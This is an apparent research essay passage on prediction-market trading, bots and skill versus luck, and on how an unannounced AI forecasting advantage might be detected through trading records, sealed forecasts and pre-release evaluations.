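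Arbitrage requires no forecasting. A trader who buys Yes at 45 cents and No at 52 pays 97 cents and collects $1 whatever the outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimated that traders made about $39.6 million on Polymarket from this and related methods. The most successful account made $2.01 million, about as much as Preseen's founder made.

These opportunities now disappear quickly in some markets. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) found only seven usable ones in 3,042 basketball markets, lasting a median of 3.6 seconds. A price that implies the wrong probability can last much longer. Anyone can see that prices of 45 and 52 cents add up to less than a dollar, but a trader who thinks a 20-cent contract is worth 30 cents can't prove it before the event.

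Alexander thinks AI can make millions without clearly beating the best human forecasters mainly because it can search tirelessly for mispriced markets. A skilled person might spend hours finding one and estimating the probability, but be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can repeat that work across hundreds of markets. Its probabilities still have to be more accurate than the market's, but that is easier in neglected markets.

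The trading records neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. Bloomberg found that bots trade in a wider range of markets than other accounts. But according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, only three of the 100 accounts that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded in the most events, so the largest traders mostly don't search widely. An AI that searches small markets would probably not be among the largest traders anyway, because each market accepts so little money.

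The records mainly support execution as the explanation for bots' earnings as a group. Preseen's earnings seem most likely to come from a combination of wide search and better probabilities, since its bots have also done well in tournaments that don't require trading. An outsider would need the founder's list of trades, with the size of each market and the time of each bet, to separate the effects of search and better probabilities.

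Trading on inside information can also look like forecasting skill. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a trader who made more than $1 million by predicting Google's Year in Search rankings, which Google staff would have known in advance. But Akey and colleagues concluded that inside information probably doesn't explain the profits of the most successful accounts.

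### Were the winners skilled or lucky?

People heard about Preseen's trading because it had gone so well. If Kalshi's prices were fair and there were no fees, a bettor with no skill would have at most a one-in-57,000 chance of ever multiplying a stake 57,000-fold. The simplest way would be to win about 16 even-money bets in a row, staking everything each time. If a million people tried this, about 17 would succeed.

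Hardly anyone bets that way for seven months, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though the number alone can't rule it out. The tournament results are better evidence because other people kept the scores. Agarwal lists first place among 164 entrants last autumn, third among 1,283 in the spring Metaculus Cup, and a win in a finance tournament called Market Pulse. Preseen's results have also varied, and its bot was only 40th in the summer cup when Alexander wrote his post.

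Most large winners have no such second record. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts in Gomez-Cram and colleagues' study showed real skill. The test misses people who made a few well-informed bets, so the rest weren't necessarily just lucky. But profit alone is clearly a poor way to identify the best forecasters. Akey and colleagues found that accounts' monthly results persisted only modestly, and that how they chose the accounts might explain even that.

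A short trading record can be misleading. In the trading contest, Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on Kalshi on 6 February but down 20% a month later.

A large number of trades can also be weak evidence of skill when they depend on one event, as Théo's did. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, by Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf, is based on Kalshi's records of $338 million in bets on the 2024 American elections. Traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and had the highest returns of any group. But in the main contract, they put 64% of their money on Trump, while people who traded only once put 73% on Harris. If Harris had won, the ranking of returns might have been very different.

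### Can other people copy the winners?

Because Polymarket's records are public, anyone can follow a successful account. ACDC's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* found that in markets on major military events, accounts whose bets resembled insiders' usually bet first, followed by large accounts and bots. The early accounts earned the highest returns, but the followers made most of the profit because they had more money.

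In October 2026, Jia and Sun tried copying accounts with good recent records. They bought $1 of the same contract within five minutes of the original purchase, provided the price had risen by no more than 5 cents. Of 20 live purchases, 13 cost more than the original trader had paid. The average difference was 0.6 cents per contract, and they lost $3.04.

A simulated version made $44.18 on 283 purchases, but one bet on the cryptocurrency Ether earned $56.07, so the others lost money overall. Neither result is strong evidence about whether copying works. On 20 even-money bets of $1, luck typically shifts the total by about $4.50 in either direction. The 0.6-cent difference is more informative, because it would reduce a follower's edge on a 50-cent contract by only 1.2 percentage points. A follower could still profit if the original trader had a large edge based on better probabilities, but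 would earn nothing from an advantage that lasted four seconds.

The selected accounts added to existing positions almost five times as often as they opened new ones. This resembles the slow trading in Kyle's model and may limit how much followers can learn from the first purchase.

### How do prediction markets treat bots and winners?

Polymarket doesn't limit or ban consistent winners as bookmakers often do, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*. Kalshi has its own trading arm, and Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, reports that it also tries to attract quantitative trading firms and hedge funds as market makers. An exchange needs someone to post prices, and automated traders can do so in thousands of markets at once.

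Polymarket's fees depend on the trade rather than on whether the trader usually wins. Eight of the ten live trades that Jia and Sun published fit a fee of

5% × (1 − price)

per dollar staked. The rate was 7% instead of 5% in a Bitcoin market, and a market on a ceasefire with Iran had no fee. At 5%, accepting a 50-cent offer costs 2.5% of the stake. This removes small edges altogether, whereas Betfair's charge on profits only reduces them.

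| Venue | Usual treatment of a consistent winner |
|---|---|
| Bookmaker | Limits stakes or closes the account |
| Racing pool | Offers rebates, but may raise fees or stop computer teams from betting late |
| Betfair | Takes up to 40% of yearly profits |
| Kalshi and Polymarket | Accept winners, and Kalshi recruits professional market makers |

The closest comparison is with American racing, where New York's racing association owns part of Elite, which serves computer betting teams, much as Kalshi owns a trading arm. Finance Magnates' *Are Prediction Markets Becoming Too Good at Taking Money?* also compares prediction markets with computer betting on horses. Unlike computer teams in a racing pool, market makers offer prices for others to accept, so casual customers may get better prices because of them.

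Casual customers still lose money overall. The Roosevelt Institute estimates that ordinary users have lost half a billion dollars on Kalshi (*Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars*, 2026). New York restricted computer betting teams in horse racing after years of complaints, when total betting on the sport had fallen. Prediction markets have less reason to impose similar limits while they keep growing, because new customers can replace those who lose and leave. Polymarket's daily users more than tripled in a year to over 150,000, according to ACDC.

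## How could an unannounced AI forecasting advantage be noticed?

The owner of an unusually good AI forecaster has the same reason to keep quiet as the betting syndicates did, because publicity attracts rivals.

Other people noticed the syndicates anyway, mainly through their winnings and their effect on the odds. An AI forecaster that bets could leave similar traces.

| Trace | What an AI forecaster might leave | Who could see it | What else could explain it |
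|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Steady gains across hundreds of unrelated markets | The exchange, or anyone on Polymarket | Fast execution, luck |
| Price moves before news | Prices that drift the right way even on questions with no insiders | The exchange, regulators, the public | Inside information |
| Beating later prices | Purchases below the price a day or a week later | The exchange, or anyone on Polymarket | Price impact, overreaction by the crowd |
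| Staff and data purchases | A somewhat larger computing bill | The developer, and whoever supplies the model | Almost any other use of AI |
| Complaints from losers | Losses concentrated among casual customers | The exchange, politicians, the public | Better execution by professionals |

### Traces in the trading records

The pattern of bets might separate a good forecaster from a fast trader or an insider, though profit alone doesn't. Insiders usually win on one subject, and fast traders buy within seconds of the news. Hardly anyone has inside information on subjects as different as court rulings, film revenues and inflation, but a good AI forecaster should win on all of them, often by betting days before any news.

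An AI that bets on many subjects can also be detected sooner. If it buys contracts at 50 cents that pay out 53% of the time, its record should be two standard errors above chance after about 1,100 independent bets, which takes less than four weeks at 300 markets a week. Benter's team, with about 470 races a season, would have needed more than two seasons to place that many bets.

The owner can hide the advantage by splitting the bets across accounts. With 20 accounts, each would be only about 0.45 standard errors ahead after those four weeks. An exchange that checks customers' identities can combine the accounts' results, but the public usually can't.

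A badly chosen filter would also miss a good forecaster. To find promising Polymarket accounts, Jia and Sun required a win rate of at least 65% over 180 days, among other things. An AI that bought contracts worth 30 cents for 20 cents would earn 50% on average but win only 30% of its bets, so this filter would exclude it. It is better to compare an account's win rate with the prices it paid. Watching accounts for longer also helps distinguish skill from luck. ForkLog reports that about 60% of the lucky winners in Gomez-Cram and colleagues' study started losing when market conditions changed.

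Researchers trying to catch insiders already look for suspicious price moves before news breaks. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) describes a study by Mitts and Ofir that flagged 210,718 account-market pairs based on the size, timing, profit and direction of the bets. Profits on these pairs totaled about $143 million, or roughly $680 per pair. *ForesightFlow* (2026) proposes a score for price moves that precede news, but warns of a substantial gap between identifying informed trading afterwards and detecting it as it happens.

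Six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million by buying Yes for as little as ten cents hours before a military strike. (*ForesightFlow* says this was the American and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, while Nechepurenko says it was an Iranian strike on Israel in October 2024.) An AI working from public information would probably look quite different. It would lose fairly often and would also move prices on questions whose answers nobody could know in advance, such as next month's rainfall.

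The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, could come across such an AI by accident while looking for wrongdoing. ForkLog's *CFTC Utilizes AI to Detect Insider Trading* reports that the agency uses AI tools to analyse trading patterns. According to Fortune (2026), the CFTC's David Miller named insider trading, manipulation and retail fraud among his priorities. Good analysis of public facts is none of these, so an investigation that found only a skilled AI would probably end without an announcement.

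Comparing each purchase with the price a day or a week later is still the quickest way to screen accounts.

### Traces outside the market

Hiring and data purchases would reveal much less about an AI than about a syndicate. Some Hong Kong racing teams employ more than 200 people. When Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's forecaster for his July Astral Codex Ten post, one forecast cost $8, took five minutes and cited 212 sources. At that price, researching 300 markets a week would cost about $125,000 a year, too little to stand out in a large company's accounts.

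Alexander suggests spending by financial firms could be a clue. Bridgewater keeps trying to hire superforecasters, and the trading firm Jane Street is building a data centre, though he says he doesn't know the details. This is weak evidence, because trading firms need computers for many other things. The company that supplies the forecaster's language model might notice a customer sending thousands of forecasting questions, but it wouldn't necessarily know how good the answers were.

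Complaints from traders who lose money are easy to see but hard to interpret. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) reports preliminary findings from a New York City Council inquiry that individuals' accounts on prediction markets had "highly disproportionate net losses" compared with institutions' accounts. Better forecasting by institutions would produce this result, but so would better execution, and there is more evidence for better execution.

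### Where the comparison with syndicates fails

A syndicate had to bet to profit from its forecasts, but an AI developer could use its own to choose which product to build, decide how many chips to order or anticipate a rival's model release. None of this has to move a market price, and outsiders would only see a company that makes good decisions.

Outsiders would need a long time to rule out luck. If a typical company's large decisions turn out well half the time and this developer's turn out well 65% of the time, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 44 decisions. Few companies make that many large, comparable decisions in a decade, and outsiders never hear about some of them. Only the developer, or an evaluator it gives access to, could realistically detect such an advantage.

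Another difference is that many traders may rely on the same model. If N forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging their forecasts is only as useful as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.7.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI traders. Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. On a treaty between America and China to slow down AI, the two systems answered 1% and 2.2%. Their answers may be similar because both weighed the evidence correctly, so the similarity doesn't prove that they share errors.

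If the errors are shared, an observer who finds 100 profitable accounts may have found just one good model. All 100 could also start losing at the same time, on a question the model forecasts poorly. But similar bets could help reveal the advantage, because unconnected accounts in prediction markets would increasingly buy the same contracts at about the same time, much as the returns of published stock-market signals began to move together.

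A regulator might take this for a conspiracy even if the owners had never spoken to each other. Cline (2026) argues in a public comment to the CFTC that current rules leave an "AI manipulation gap" and proposes a framework for problems caused by autonomous systems rather than by a person's intent.

A new AI model can reach every customer on the day it is released, whereas syndicates' methods took years to reach rivals through departing staff. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised forecasters, which suggests that a private method might stay ahead for months. The seven-year half-life of stock-market signals is probably a poor guide to how long an AI forecasting advantage would last.

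A developer can keep its advantage for longer by not releasing the model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) discusses Model 2, which Anthropic had tested but not released. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. This shows that a developer can have a considerably stronger model than outsiders can test, though it doesn't show that Model 2 forecasts well.

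After a new model is released, the best evidence of an advantage might be in market prices. If the model forecasts much better than older ones, prices should become more accurate in many unrelated markets within weeks, while the profits of existing AI traders fall. Researchers could measure how accurate prices are a month before settlement and compare the results from before and after the release. They would have to compare similar questions, because a change in difficulty can easily hide a change in skill.

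Finally, bettors can score a racing model's forecasts within minutes, but nobody can score a forecast about colds in 2040 for another 14 years. A lead on questions that resolve within three months is only weak evidence of a lead on questions that take decades. Alexander was unwilling to accept the AI forecasts on the treaty, partly because he thinks such questions are unlike the ones on which these systems have proved accurate.

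### Where an advantage should appear first

The successful syndicates had frequent results, a way to stake large sums, and information that the price didn't reflect. Small prediction markets that settle quickly provide frequent results, and their prices often miss information, which may be why Preseen could grow so fast on Kalshi. But these markets don't accept large stakes, so an AI would soon have to bet elsewhere.

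Alexander expects finance to change next because it is full of data, and machines tend to do well in such fields. It also has daily results and almost unlimited stakes. But many well-equipped firms already study the same data, much as analysts had studied baseball before Benter's team failed to beat it. An AI's lead therefore seems more likely to appear in lightly traded shares than in those of the largest companies.

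Tournament results also suggest that AI first does well on questions with plenty of data. On ForecastBench, AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions before they did on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that by mid-July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions. If a system's first clear lead were on questions about secret military operations, inside information would be a more likely explanation than skill.

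### Early and late signs

| Sign | Typical delay | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test on past events | None, possible before release | Developer |
| ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard | About 10 days | Public |
| Market prices moving towards unpublished forecasts | Days to weeks | Whoever holds the forecasts |
| ForecastBench's main leaderboard | At least 50 days | Public |
| Metaculus' comparison with its Pros | Several months | Public |
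| A trader's profits | Weeks to months | Exchange |
| Complaints and official inquiries | Often years | Public |

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the closest thing to a permanent public monitor. Metaculus gives the major models the same instructions on most of its open questions, holds a $50,000 tournament for bots every four months, and has its Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions. MiniBench, a smaller tournament that runs every two weeks, could reveal a large jump in forecasting ability early, but each round has too few questions to detect a small one.

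An unannounced advantage can appear on a public leaderboard. In July the Forecasting Research Institute noted that an anonymous entry had also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. But anonymous entries need the same checks as any others. Dominus found that one of them, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts.

An owner who wants complete secrecy can stay out of tournaments, so leaderboards show only a minimum for how good the best AI forecaster is. If public systems are as good as the best human forecasters, a developer with a stronger unreleased model may already be ahead of those people, but leaderboards can't confirm this.

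### How to test for an advantage directly

The most direct approach is to ask the developer for forecasts and score them later. To prevent anyone from changing the forecasts, the developer can seal them in four steps:

1. An outside evaluator chooses the questions and records the market prices.
2. The developer puts its forecasts in a file and publishes the file's **hash**, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
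3. Once the events have happened, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can check it against the hash.
4. The evaluator combines the forecasts with the recorded prices, using weights estimated on other questions, and checks whether the combination beats the prices alone.

The evaluator must allow only one sealed file per test. Otherwise, a developer could seal 100 files, open only the best one, and look skilled even if it had guessed.

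The number of questions depends on how far the forecasts improve on the price. Suppose the true chance of each event is p and the combined forecast is right, while the price is off by d. The combined forecast's Brier score is then better by d² on average, and it takes about

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

independent questions for this improvement to reach two standard errors. For chances near 50%, that is 400 questions if the price is off by 10 percentage points and 1,600 if it is off by 5. The improvement of 0.005 that Alur and colleagues found by combining their system with market prices would take about 800.

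An evaluator looking for an advantage should favour questions with market prices nearer the middle of the range, because Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market where the market was least certain.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves large numbers of varied questions, which would make big tests much cheaper. But a newly written question has no market price unless someone opens a market on it, so these questions are better for comparing AI systems with each other or with people than with markets.

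The evaluator can also get a result before the events happen, by checking whether market prices move towards the AI's forecasts. If prices move an average of one percentage point towards the forecasts within a week, with a standard deviation of five points, the average movement would reach two standard errors after about 100 questions. Because the forecasts are sealed, they can't have moved the prices, which removes one of the main problems with judging a bettor by the closing price. The price movements would also give some evidence on long-range questions, although other traders might be moving towards the same mistake.

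Fresh human forecasts matter because the market may be weak or missing. Good Judgment argues that another single round of superforecasters on ForecastBench would "merely reset the clock". Metaculus partly avoids this problem by using its Pros every season. A good test would also use human forecasters every season, and would hide the AI's forecasts from them.

Dominus proposes an easier improvement, marking on the leaderboard the score an entrant would get by copying the market price. Evaluators could also run each system with and without the price, as ForecastBench does with its own models. A system that scores much worse without the price probably does little useful research of its own.

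### Testing models before release

Sealed forecasts take weeks or months to score, which is too slow if the developer wants to evaluate a new model before releasing it. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues present a faster test with 1,417 questions about past events. The AI researches them in a fixed offline collection of 15 million documents, so it can't look up the answers online. They report that the test can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score and can show whether a system is better at research or at judgment.

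A developer could run this test entirely on its own computers. The main risk is that a new model may have learned the outcomes in training, so the questions must be about events after its training data ends. A model may also score below its ability, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

The forecasts most useful to a developer internally are often conditional, such as how much a product would earn if the company built it. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The institute is working on a new test. It is also using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see the effect. If AI still does worse on conditional questions, a developer's secret advantage may be smaller than its AI's tournament scores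 suggest.

Developers already publish the results of many other tests in **system cards**, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 names three areas that the company evaluates under its safety policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and serious misalignment. Forecasting world events is not among them. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes a "time series forecasting" task among its tests of AI research, alongside training language models and writing a compiler. That task involves predicting a series of numbers, which is a different skill from judging whether a government will fall.

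No laboratory or regulator appears to have published a proposal to monitor unreleased models for superior forecasting, but the arrangements for doing so partly exist. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that METR, an outside evaluator, also tested the models' abilities. Anthropic's August risk report covered a model the company hadn't released. Either kind of document could include a forecasting score.

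Market regulators have focused on problems other than unusual forecasting skill. Selig (2026), the CFTC's chairman, told a House committee in April that he was upgrading the agency's surveillance tools to catch fraud, manipulation and insider trading. The agency's June proposal concerns which contracts an exchange may list (Congressional Research Service, *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, 2026). Exchanges must already prevent manipulation and protect customers from abusive practices, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). They therefore have more reason to look for cheating than for customers who are simply very good at forecasting.

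### Do markets make monitoring unnecessary?

There is a reasonable case that nobody needs to monitor for a hidden forecasting advantage. An owner who trades on better forecasts pushes prices towards them, and everyone else can read those prices for free. The profits attract rivals, as they have on Kalshi, and the next model release spreads the ability further. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, there is little advantage to hide.

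That limit is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that a limit borrowed from sports would have been far too low for Metaculus questions, where superforecasters had already removed three times as much uncertainty as that limit allowed.

The rest of the argument works fairly well for busy markets, but not for forecasts the owner never trades on or questions with no market. It also assumes that traders make different mistakes. If most of the money follows one model, its errors can distort the market price, with too few independent traders left to correct them.

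Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to hit a ceiling near human performance in both forecasting and persuasion. Alexander thinks that if AI far surpasses the best human forecasters, we should worry that it will do the same in other skills. If he is right, a hidden lead in forecasting would matter even if it had no effect on any market.

Checking for an advantage would also be cheap for a company developing a frontier model. At FutureSearch's price of $8 per forecast, 1,600 forecasts would cost $12,800, not counting the evaluator's time or the human comparison group. The test could therefore be worth running even if it rarely found an advantage.
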